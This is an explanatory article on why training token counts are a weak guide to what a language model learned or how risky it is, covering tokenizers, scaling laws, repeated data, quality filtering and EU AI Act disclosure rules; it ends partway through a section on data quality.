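# Why token counts poorly indicate what a model learned and what risk it poses

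## What a token count is and why it is used to judge models

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting each token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are the short pieces into which software cuts the text. A model's token count is the number of tokens it was trained on. Developers of openly available models often publish this figure. In the European Union, officials may consider it when they decide whether a model carries "systemic risk", the legal term for large-scale danger to public health, safety or society.

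Token count is an appealing way to judge models because it is a single number, it has grown from hundreds of billions to tens of trillions in a few years, and developers tend to disclose little else about their data. How much anyone can infer from it about what a model learned or what harm it could do depends on reasoning that people seldom explain.

### Tokens, tokenizers and loss

A program called a tokenizer does the cutting. Most tokenizers use pieces shorter than a word, as a compromise between single characters and whole words. Single characters would make every text very long, and each piece would carry little meaning. Whole words would require an enormous list, which would still miss rare words. To build the list (the vocabulary), engineers usually run an algorithm such as byte-pair encoding over a sample of text. The algorithm starts from the smallest units, finds the pair of neighbouring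 pieces that occurs most often, merges that pair into a new piece, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 pieces.

Common words become one token and rare words several. A popular rule of thumb puts an English token at about four characters, or three quarters of a word. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) found this rule too simple. For example, the tokenizer of the early Llama models splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while DeepSeek V3's splits it into five.

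In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token over and over. At each position it assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the average loss falls. Researchers then measure the loss on held-out text, which they have kept out of training, to see whether the model has learned something general. (The average runs over tokens, so losses from models with different tokenizers are not directly comparable.)

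Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. Many now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Compute and the Chinchilla law

Engineers care about the token count first of all because it sets the bill. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a simple approximation gives it:

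C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens seen, counting every repetition. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and N then counts only that fraction. For example, Trinity Large, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) includes in a list of open models, has 400 billion parameters, but its N is 13 billion.

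Until 2022 developers spent extra compute mostly on bigger models. An analysis from 2020 had recommended that a tenfold budget go into 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens, and most of the large models of the time, from 175 to 530 billion parameters, trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss to a formula:

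L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by the limited number of tokens. The researchers estimated the constants from their runs. Each doubling of the tokens shrinks the last term by the same proportion (about 19 percent if β is 0.3) and doesn't change the other two, so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before.

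For a fixed compute budget, loss was lowest when parameters and tokens grew in equal proportion. The rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates, is about 20 tokens per parameter. To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as their organisation's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent.

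That result is the main historical reason to expect more from a model trained on more tokens. But Gopher and Chinchilla used the same dataset, in slightly different proportions, and their tokenizers shared about 94 percent of their tokens. The researchers reported that every run in the analysis used less than one full pass over the data, so the fit does not cover repeated data. They also expected larger datasets to help only if the data was of high quality, though they called this speculative. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which better data lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Within one training recipe, more tokens mean lower loss, but comparing two companies' counts applies the scaling law outside the conditions in which it was tested.

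Even when models share a training recipe, a token count means little without the size of the model. Meta released Llama 3.1 in several sizes, and the smallest and largest versions were trained on almost the same number of tokens. The figures below come from Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and its model card (a short public description), *Llama 3.1 8B*. The tokens per parameter and the compute are calculated from those figures.

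| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 405 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | about 15 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1,900 | about 39 |
| Compute (6 × N × D) | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| MMLU, before post-training | 66.7% | 85.2% |

The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the larger model, which matches the figure Meta reports. The larger model took a little over fifty times as much compute as the smaller one, nearly all because it has more parameters.

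Meta deliberately trained its small models, including the 8B, well past the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run and extra training improves them without raising that cost. A high token count can therefore reflect a developer's effort to save on running costs. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, in the *ÜberWeb* list, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, using about a hundredth of the compute. Ranking the two by tokens would put the smaller model first.

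### Where European law uses the number

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", which include large language models, and also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or if the Commission designates it after considering the criteria in Annex XIII.

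Point (b) of that annex, "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens", is one of seven criteria. The others, in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, an online copy of the text, are the number of parameters, the training compute, the types of input and output (such as biological sequences), results on capability tests, reach among business users, and the number of registered end-users. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes designation as an "overall assessment", so a large token count would not be enough by itself. The Commission writes in its published answers about AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Point (b) is also loosely worded, because tokens can measure a dataset's size but not its quality.

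A separate article obliges providers of all general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider ticks one of three boxes for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The provider may instead give an approximate size in another unit. The middle band spans a factor of ten thousand and would include both GPT-3, with 300 billion tokens, and Llama 2, whose corpus was six times as large. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B would both fall in the top band. The summary exists mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The Commission kept the ranges "very broad" to protect trade secrets and did not design them to measure danger. Few summaries existed in the first months. *Quality Assessment of Public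 Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five in a search that ran up to 12 January 2026.

### The argument from count to risk

Someone who treats a large token count as a warning sign relies on three premises, usually without stating them:

1. A token count names one comparable quantity, so that a trillion tokens in one developer's report is the same amount of material as a trillion in another's.
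2. Models that have seen equal numbers of tokens have learned roughly equal amounts.
3. Risk grows with the total.

The argument needs all of them. If counts are not comparable, there is nothing to rank. If equal counts can go with unequal learning, the ranking is not one of capability. And a more capable model need not be more dangerous in a given respect. Hoffmann and colleagues met a mild case of this: Chinchilla had seen more than four times as many tokens as Gopher, yet a classifier gave the two models' unprompted text almost the same average toxicity score, 0.087 against 0.081. (Offensive language is a long way from help with a cyberattack, so the example should not carry much weight.)

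Defenders of token counts can fairly reply that the premises need to hold only approximately. An official who wants to separate small training runs from enormous ones can tolerate a 20% error, but hardly a fivefold one. Whether counts are comparable therefore depends on how far they diverge, and for which data.

### One text, many counts

Roberts and colleagues ran ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text, including essays, source code and the digits of pi. For most kinds, the number of characters per token differed by roughly 20 to 50 percent between tokenizers. For digits and emojis, it differed by 100 percent. Even with the same tokenizer, a token covered about 25 percent more characters in essays than in technical papers, so a collection of technical papers yields more tokens than a collection of essays with the same number of characters.

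Meta's change of tokenizer shows how much the choice of tokenizer can affect a token count. On a sample of English, the Llama 2 tokenizer averaged 3.17 characters per token and the Llama 3 tokenizer 3.94. If Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens were all English of that kind, they would hold about 59 trillion characters, which the Llama 2 tokenizer would split into 18.6 trillion tokens. By the same arithmetic, a corpus of 9 trillion Llama 3 tokens would become about 11 trillion Llama 2 tokens and move up a band in the EU template, even though the text is the same. The template lets providers choose whether to disclose their tokenization method. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) notes that a few models work on raw bytes instead of using a tokenizer. For the same English text, the developer of such a model would report about four times Llama 3's count.

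The differences are much larger across languages. Researchers measure them with parallel text, the same sentences in translation, and divide the token count in one language by the count in English. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) gives the ratio for Hindi as 4.78 with GPT-4's tokenizer, 4.43 with Qwen2.5's and 2.81 with DeepSeek-V3's. For Marathi, the ratios are 5.04, 4.61 and 3.00. The paper notes that a tokenizer that handles English badly can seem better at other languages than it is, because a high English count lowers the ratio.

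Comparing tokenizers on identical text in a single language avoids that problem. In *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026), the largest count for a given English text was 1.22 times the smallest. The ratio was between 1.09 and 1.21 for programming languages and more than five for Tamil and Khmer. Tamil needed 7.65 times as many tokens as English with the Llama 3 vocabulary but 1.47 times as many with the Gemma 3 vocabulary. The widest gap between languages reported in the literature is about fifteenfold, a figure from 2023 that *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) repeats.

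The tokenizer's effect on the comparison depends on the corpus. Only about 8 percent of Llama 3's pretraining tokens, roughly 1.2 trillion, were multilingual. If another tokenizer had tripled that number and left the rest unchanged, the total would have risen by 16 percent. So for corpora made mostly of English and code, differences between tokenizers make a comparison less precise but still useful. For a model built mainly for Tamil or Khmer speakers, the count could be several times too high or too low, and an outsider who did not know the tokenizer could not correct it.

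In *Beyond Text Compression*, Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) tested whether these differences matter for learning. They trained otherwise similar models on the same body of mostly English text and varied only the tokenizer, with vocabularies from 32,000 to 256,000 entries. The larger models, with about 2.7 billion parameters, were about equally good at English, with average scores on English reasoning tests ranging only from 54.7 to 56.3.

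In translation, by contrast, a model of about 350 million parameters with a multilingual tokenizer made smaller errors, after further training on translated text, than a 2.7-billion-parameter model with the GPT-2 tokenizer, which suits English. Converting every token count into characters therefore can't fully fix the comparison, because for some languages how the tokenizer splits text changes what a model learns.

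### Tokens that are not text

The word "token" is also used for pieces of images and speech. Many vision models divide a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels makes 196 tokens. Doubling the resolution in each direction raises the count to 784, although the picture shows the same scene. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes experiments in which Meta converted speech recordings into token representations and fed them to its language model.

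Token counts are even harder to compare for DNA. Some biological models treat every base, one of the four chemical letters of the genetic code, as a token, and others group six bases into one, so the same genome can have six times as many tokens for one model as for another. A single base carries at most 2 bits of information, while a token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 can carry up to 17, though in ordinary prose it carries far less. A trillion bases and a trillion text tokens both count as "a trillion tokens", but it is hard to think of a purpose for which they are the same amount. The Commission's template sensibly avoids adding such things together by having providers count images by number and audio and video by the hour, and name their own unit for anything else. Annex XIII has no comparable rule, and tokens are the only measure it gives as an example.

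### What developers leave out of the total

Two developers who use the same tokenizer and train only on English could still publish token counts that do not match, because each decides which tokens to include. In the Llama 3.1 model card, Meta states that "Token counts refer to pretraining data only". The 15 trillion tokens therefore exclude the more than 25 million synthetic examples, written by models, that are listed on the card as data for fine-tuning, which is part of post-training. The count also does not reflect Meta's use of the largest model to improve the quality of the smaller ones during post-training. The EU summary covers data from all stages of training, so a provider who filled it in correctly could report a different total from the one on its model card.

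Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to say which tokens belong in the count. Suppose a developer has a dataset of 1,000 problems of 200 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens in total. If the model writes 16 attempts at every problem and each attempt runs to 5,000 tokens, training may process 80 million tokens of the model's own text, 400 times the size of the original set. Processing this text takes compute and changes the model, but nobody collected it, and it did not exist before training began. Under the template, providers report the size of the data after pre-processing and before training, and may leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate, so a provider could reasonably omit this text. An outsider who put the published count into the compute formula would then miss the compute used on it.

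Repetition causes the same trouble in pretraining. The compute formula uses all the tokens a model sees, including repeats, but dataset descriptions normally give the size of a single pass. A developer who trains on a 1-trillion-token dataset four times can truthfully report either 1 trillion or 4 trillion tokens. The two figures are close for Llama 3, since Meta gives about 15 trillion tokens for the corpus and 15.6 trillion for training the 405B model. When a developer reports only "36 trillion tokens", the model could have seen 36 trillion tokens of fresh text or 9 trillion tokens four times.

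## Repeated data: tokens seen and unique tokens

A model trained on one pass over 36 trillion tokens and a model trained on four passes over 9 trillion have both seen 36 trillion tokens, but they differ in unique tokens, which count each passage only once. Whether this difference matters depends on how much a model still learns from text it has already seen.

Developers repeat text because good text is running short. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Developers also repeat text to give good sources more weight. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-3, which was trained for 3.4 epochs (full passes) on its Wikipedia text but less than one on its web text.

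### Why a second pass teaches less

When a model first trains on a paragraph about a chemical plant, its prediction errors come from everything it hasn't yet learned, including grammar, chemistry and the name of the town. The resulting parameter updates make its errors smaller on the second pass, so it learns less from the same paragraph.

Repetition also changes the kind of errors that remain. The model learns grammar and basic chemistry early because thousands of documents share them. After several passes over the same paragraph, more of the error comes from details that occur only there, such as a phone number or a typing mistake. The model can remove those errors only by storing the details, which doesn't help it predict any other text. Storing them is called memorisation, as opposed to generalisation, which is learning patterns that also hold in new text.

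Researchers can see one replace the other by comparing training loss with held-out loss. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained small models repeatedly on 10 to 100 million unique tokens of web text. Held-out loss fell for roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Jha and colleagues trained an 80-million-parameter model for 512 epochs. Its training loss fell below 0.01, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 99 percent.

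Memorisation can also damage skills unrelated to the repeated text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of them unique but some from a small subset repeated many times. They tested copying by giving each model the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times in a row and measuring how well it predicted the text. When repeated data made up 3 percent of the training tokens, at the most harmful number of repeats, models copied only as well as models a third of their size, while their overall held-out loss matched that of models about 15 percent smaller. The researchers traced part of the damage to induction heads, small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. They suspect that memorising the subset took up capacity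 that the models would otherwise have used for such general mechanisms.

### The 2023 formula for effective tokens

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, put a number on the declining value of repeats. They defined effective tokens as the amount of fresh text that would have lowered the loss as much as the repeated text did. They then assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the previous showing. With U unique tokens, the value of successive passes forms a geometric series:

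D' = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + …

Summing the series, and replacing the powers with an exponential that is nearly equal when δ is small, gives

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R / R*))

Here D' is the number of effective tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is (1 − δ)/δ. When R is much smaller than R*, D' nearly equals the number of tokens seen. As R grows, D' levels off at U × (1 + R*).

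The researchers trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, and fitted the formula to 182 of the runs. The fit gave an R* of 15.39, so each pass is worth about 94 percent as much as the one before. For 100 billion unique tokens and four epochs, R is 3 and the expression in brackets is 0.177. Multiplying by 15.39 gives 2.73, so the three repeats are worth 273 billion fresh tokens and the whole run is worth 373 billion. The table shows the same calculation for longer runs.

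| Epochs | Tokens seen | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion |
| 100 | 10 trillion | 1.64 trillion |

Going from 40 to 100 epochs adds 6 trillion tokens seen and only about 0.12 trillion effective tokens.

To test a small number of repetitions directly, the researchers trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters each, one for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens and the other for one epoch on 178 billion. The model trained on repeated data finished with a held-out loss only 0.5 percent higher. Many engineers took from this the rule that repeating data for up to four epochs is nearly as good as using fresh data.

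The formula is weaker at high repeat counts, because D' can never fall. Muennighoff and colleagues saw runs in which extra epochs raised the loss. Before fitting the formula, they removed the runs of this kind that they could identify. They expected that suitable regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising) could prevent this. They also used a single R* for every model size.

### When more passes make a model worse

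Later researchers kept the runs that got worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 epochs. In the simplest version of their law, repeated tokens count as fully as fresh ones, but repetition adds a penalty:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U

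The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula, with every repeat included in the token count. The last term is the added loss from overfitting, where memorisation makes predictions on new text worse. This term grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. P is a constant estimated from the runs.

To test a more flexible version of the law, the researchers used it to plan a training run with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, while the 2023 law gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs. When they trained both models, the larger one reached a perplexity (the exponential of the held-out loss, so lower is better) of 17.7, and the smaller one reached 19.3.

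Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found nearly the same penalty with a different method. They compared each repeated run with one epoch on the same unique tokens and with one epoch on as many fresh tokens as the repeated run had seen. The second epoch was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh data, which supports the older finding that a little repetition is almost as good as fresh data. But about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than that pass. The additional compute had made those models worse, which cannot happen under the 2023 formula.

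Their results also explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. With 1 billion unique tokens for every model, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the researchers gave larger models proportionally more unique text, the best number hardly changed, staying around four on web text. Larger models overfit sooner when they are given only as much unique text as a small model, but not simply because they are large.

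Researchers still disagree about how the value of repeats changes as a model gets more tokens per parameter. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) kept the form of the 2023 formula but let R* vary. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted constants give an R* of about 8 for a model with 100 million parameters and about 4 for one with 600 million. An R* of 4 would put the ceiling at five times the unique tokens, instead of sixteen. They found that R* also falls as fresh tokens per parameter increase, and they project that four epochs is right only for models of about 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio.

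Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend. In their runs, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300. They attribute the difference to method. Qin and colleagues inferred the value of a repeat from a fitted curve, where a tiny misfit in the loss can change the answer a great deal, while Chai and Xiong read it from measured one-epoch runs. The direct measurement deserves more weight, but the largest model in either study had 2 billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at the size of a leading commercial model.

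### Differences between subjects and between architectures

Developers often repeat a scarce, valuable part of a corpus and mix it with web text that the model sees once. They rarely repeat a whole corpus evenly. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this practice with code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text. Each run used one of these domains. Its unique tokens equalled 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the total training tokens, and the model saw them between one and seven times. Unrepeated web text filled the rest. Larger models trained on proportionally more tokens, at a constant ratio of more than 100 per parameter.

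The best number of passes depended mostly on the subject. It was around five for mathematics and lower for the other three subjects. Across all the settings, the best number had a correlation of −0.94 with the lowest loss the model reached on that kind of text, so subjects that the model could predict well benefited from more passes. Larger models did best with slightly more repetition (a correlation of 0.40), while the amount of unique text had almost no correlation with the best number (0.02). With only four subjects, the correlation with loss can't establish a general rule.

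Other experiments give reason for caution about such a rule. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on seven sources and found that repetition did more harm with the more predictable ones. After 16 epochs on code from GitHub, the loss was 0.16 bits per byte (a measure that can be compared across tokenizers) above its best value, while on books it had not risen. Jha and colleagues, however, found nearly the same pattern for web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedic text. Li and colleagues used a different set-up, diluting the repeated text with web pages and using much larger budgets per parameter. There is fairly good evidence that the subject can matter, but it remains unsettled which subjects can be repeated most without harm.

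The effect of repeating data also depends on the model's design. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network are split into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Training therefore takes less computation than for a dense model with the same total number of parameters, which uses all of them for every token. Jha and colleagues compared the two types at 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters (those used for any one token), with the same number of tokens seen. The mixture-of-experts models did better on fresh data, but repetition noticeably worsened their loss starting at 4 epochs, compared with 8 for the dense models. By 32 epochs, they did worse than the dense models.

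Total parameters explained the pattern better than active parameters. The curve for a dense model with 200 million parameters fell between those of two mixture-of-experts models with 158 and 244 million total parameters, although each of these used only 80 million per token. This is likely because routing stabilizes early. By the second half of training, more than 90 percent of test tokens went to the same main expert from one check to the next, so each expert trained repeatedly on the same small share of the data.

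This makes published figures harder to use. Trinity Large counts as a 13-billion-parameter model in the compute formula, but if the finding holds at that scale, Trinity Large's tolerance for repetition would be closer to that of a model thirty times as large.

### Heavy repetition of a small part

Repeating a small portion of an otherwise fresh corpus can be surprisingly harmful. Hernandez and colleagues drew 90 percent of the training tokens from unique text and the other 10 percent from a repeated subset of varying size. When a subset equal to 0.1 percent of the training tokens appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one with 400 million. Larger subsets repeated a few times did less harm, as did tiny ones repeated many thousands of times. Their explanation is that a model can memorise a tiny subset using little of its capacity and can't memorise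 a very large one, but memorising a subset of intermediate size takes up much of its capacity.

Every model in that study saw 100 billion tokens, so the small ones had far more data per parameter than the large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on models with 34 to 344 million parameters, using token budgets that followed the Chinchilla ratio. They kept the share of repeated data at 10 percent and again found the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats. Harm peaked at about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens for the largest model, and at about 1,400 repeats of a pool of 50,000 tokens for the smallest.

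The worst settings raised held-out loss by 1.0 to 4.2 percent. Loss falls so slowly with compute that even these small increases correspond to a large loss of compute. At its worst repeat count, the largest model did only as well as a model trained without repetition using 67 percent of the compute. The conversion from loss to compute uses a curve through just six runs, and the researchers are more certain that loss peaks at a middle repeat count than they are of the exact percentage. They also reproduced the peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points, so it doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to language models.

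The order of the repeats can matter as much as their number. Chai and Xiong gave models the same tokens the same number of times, but in one version showed each block of text several times in a row. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the repeats across epochs.

### Getting more out of a fixed corpus

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a fixed set of 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. They used two old techniques, weight decay and ensembling. Weight decay is a form of regularisation that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to fit one-off details. For the models with the most parameters relative to their data, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. Ensembling means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Each model overfits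 differently, so averaging cancels some of the errors.

The researchers measured the gain by how much more data the standard recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. With stronger weight decay, a single model with 1.4 billion parameters matched the standard recipe given 2.09 times as much data, and an ensemble of five such models matched it given 3.75 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. A single small model trained on the original data and text written by an ensemble of eight kept 83 percent of that ensemble's advantage, so most of the benefit remains without running an ensemble after training.

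In a more practical test, they continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained with the original settings on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble because the batch size and number of epochs were not tuned in the same way for the 73-billion-token run. That tuning alone raised a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent.

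Other groups report similar gains, though they disagree somewhat about which technique works. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times the usual setting cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. Yang and colleagues found that four models together reached a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, for the same compute. Jha and colleagues saw almost no benefit from weight decay, though they raised it to at most four times the usual setting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped them much more. None of the methods they tried made repeated data as good as fresh data.

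### What a regulator could infer from both totals

A regulator who knew both totals could divide tokens seen by unique tokens to get the average number of epochs. If the average is four or less, tokens seen is a reasonable guide to how much the model had to learn from. Under the 2023 formula, 9 trillion tokens seen four times are worth 33.5 trillion fresh ones, 7 percent less than the 36 trillion seen. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes for four epochs on a billion unique tokens, the repeats kept between 59 and 81 percent of the value of fresh text, and the largest model they compared had the lowest figure. If repeats kept only 59 percent of their value, the 36 trillion tokens would be worth about 25 trillion fresh ones. That difference is real, but too small to make an official confuse a small training run with an enormous one.

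If the average number of passes is high, the regulator would know that tokens seen overstates the learning, but not by how much. A model that went through 100 billion tokens 40 times has seen 4 trillion, and even the optimistic 2023 formula treats these as equivalent to 1.5 trillion unique tokens. The overfitting penalty depends on parameters per unique token. With the same totals for tokens seen and unique tokens, it would be 70 times as large for a model with 70 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion, if the simple law held that far. The training recipe also matters, and neither total reflects it.

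The number of unique tokens also depends on what counts as a copy. Developers usually remove exact copies and near-copies, but they decide how similar two texts must be to count as near-copies. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the parameter updates that a document and its translation would each cause. The two updates had little in common in weak models but pointed in increasingly similar directions in more capable ones. A translation therefore acts more like a repeat as models improve, and the same dataset can hold less distinct material for a strong model than for a weak one.

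The greatest weakness of the average is that it doesn't show which text the developer repeated. In the experiment by Chudnovsky and colleagues, the largest model saw about 6.9 billion tokens, of which 6.2 billion were unique. The repetition wasted a third of the compute, although the average was only 1.11 epochs. A low average could also lead a regulator to underestimate danger, because a model may memorise a hazardous procedure that it has seen many times even while its general performance suffers. In one of the settings that Li and colleagues used, the model sees a set of medical texts four times, and these make up a tenth of its training. The average is 1.08 epochs, and it would be the same if the repeated text were Wikipedia.

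## Quality filtering: choosing better text at the same token count

Two developers can train models of the same size on the same number of unrepeated tokens and get very different results because they chose different text. Most large training sets begin as web pages, and much of the web is menus, advertisements, spam and garbled text. Developers discard most of the text they collect, and their choice of what to keep can affect the model more than doubling the number of tokens would.

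### How developers turn web pages into a training set

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) documented one such pipeline in detail in *DataComp-LM*. They started with the 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, collected before 2023. Their final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2 percent of the original tokens. To measure what each step contributed, they trained models that differed only in their data and compared average scores on 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

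The pipeline begins with extraction, in which a program pulls the readable text out of a page's code. How well it does this affects the model's performance. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 24.1 when trained on text from a careful extractor and 20.7 when trained on the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies.

The next filters are heuristic rules, which are simple checks that don't require understanding the text. One rule keeps pages that appear to be in English, another drops pages that repeat the same lines or phrases too often, and another requires at least two occurrences of common words such as "the" and "of". Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied these rules to a random sample of the same pool. Applied alone, the English rule left 28 percent of the tokens, the repetition rule 45 percent and the common-word rule 50 percent.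 The full set of rules left 13 percent.

Deduplication then removes copies and near-copies. Li, Fang and colleagues tried two methods and found almost no difference between the resulting models.

Finally, a classifier scores every remaining document, and the developer keeps those above a cut-off. Li, Fang and colleagues trained theirs on about 200,000 examples of text they wanted more of and as many random web pages. The good examples came from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier is a small program that looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words. The team kept the 10 percent of documents that it scored highest.

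Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what such a score measures. A perfect classifier would give a document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good(x) is the probability of finding document x among the good examples, and p_web(x) is the probability of finding it on the ordinary web. A document three times as likely among the good examples as on the web scores 0.75. A document can therefore score high because it is rare on the web, even if it is not typical of the good examples.

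### Quality as a score on chosen tests

Researchers mostly define quality by results. They hold the model, the training recipe and the number of tokens fixed, and they call one dataset better than another if the model trained on it scores higher on a chosen set of tests. (Developers also filter for safety, which is a different aim.)

Intuition is a poor guide to quality in this sense. When Li, Fang and colleagues used Wikipedia for the classifier's good examples, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7, compared with 41.0 when they used the instructions and Reddit posts. Adding Wikipedia, books and other respected sources to weaker web datasets improved 1.4-billion-parameter models, but adding them to DCLM-Baseline lowered the score by 1.2 points. Human ratings of documents were also of limited use. Some developers now choose the classifier's examples by experiment. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes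 a pipeline based on the hypothesis that text which improves a model in training will also make good examples for a classifier.

The ranking of datasets changes with the test. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained 3.4-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens from each of three public datasets. FineWeb-Edu, whose makers selected pages for educational value, gave the best scores on science questions. DCLM-Baseline was best on two tests about everyday situations. C4, an older and more loosely filtered dataset, was best on two other tests of common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA.

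Test scores can improve while loss gets worse. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on text filtered with increasing strictness. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on grade-school science questions generally rose. But for most of the example sets they used to define good text, the loss on those same examples fell at first and then rose, in some cases above the loss of a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

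### How much better text is worth

*DataComp-LM* is still useful because it kept the model and training recipe fixed. The table compares FineWeb-Edu with DCLM-Baseline using a model with about 7 billion parameters. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25 percent.

| Dataset | Tokens seen | MMLU | Average on 22 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 26.3% | 38.7 |
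| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 37.3% | 41.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 38.3% | 44.1 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 50.8% | 48.9 |

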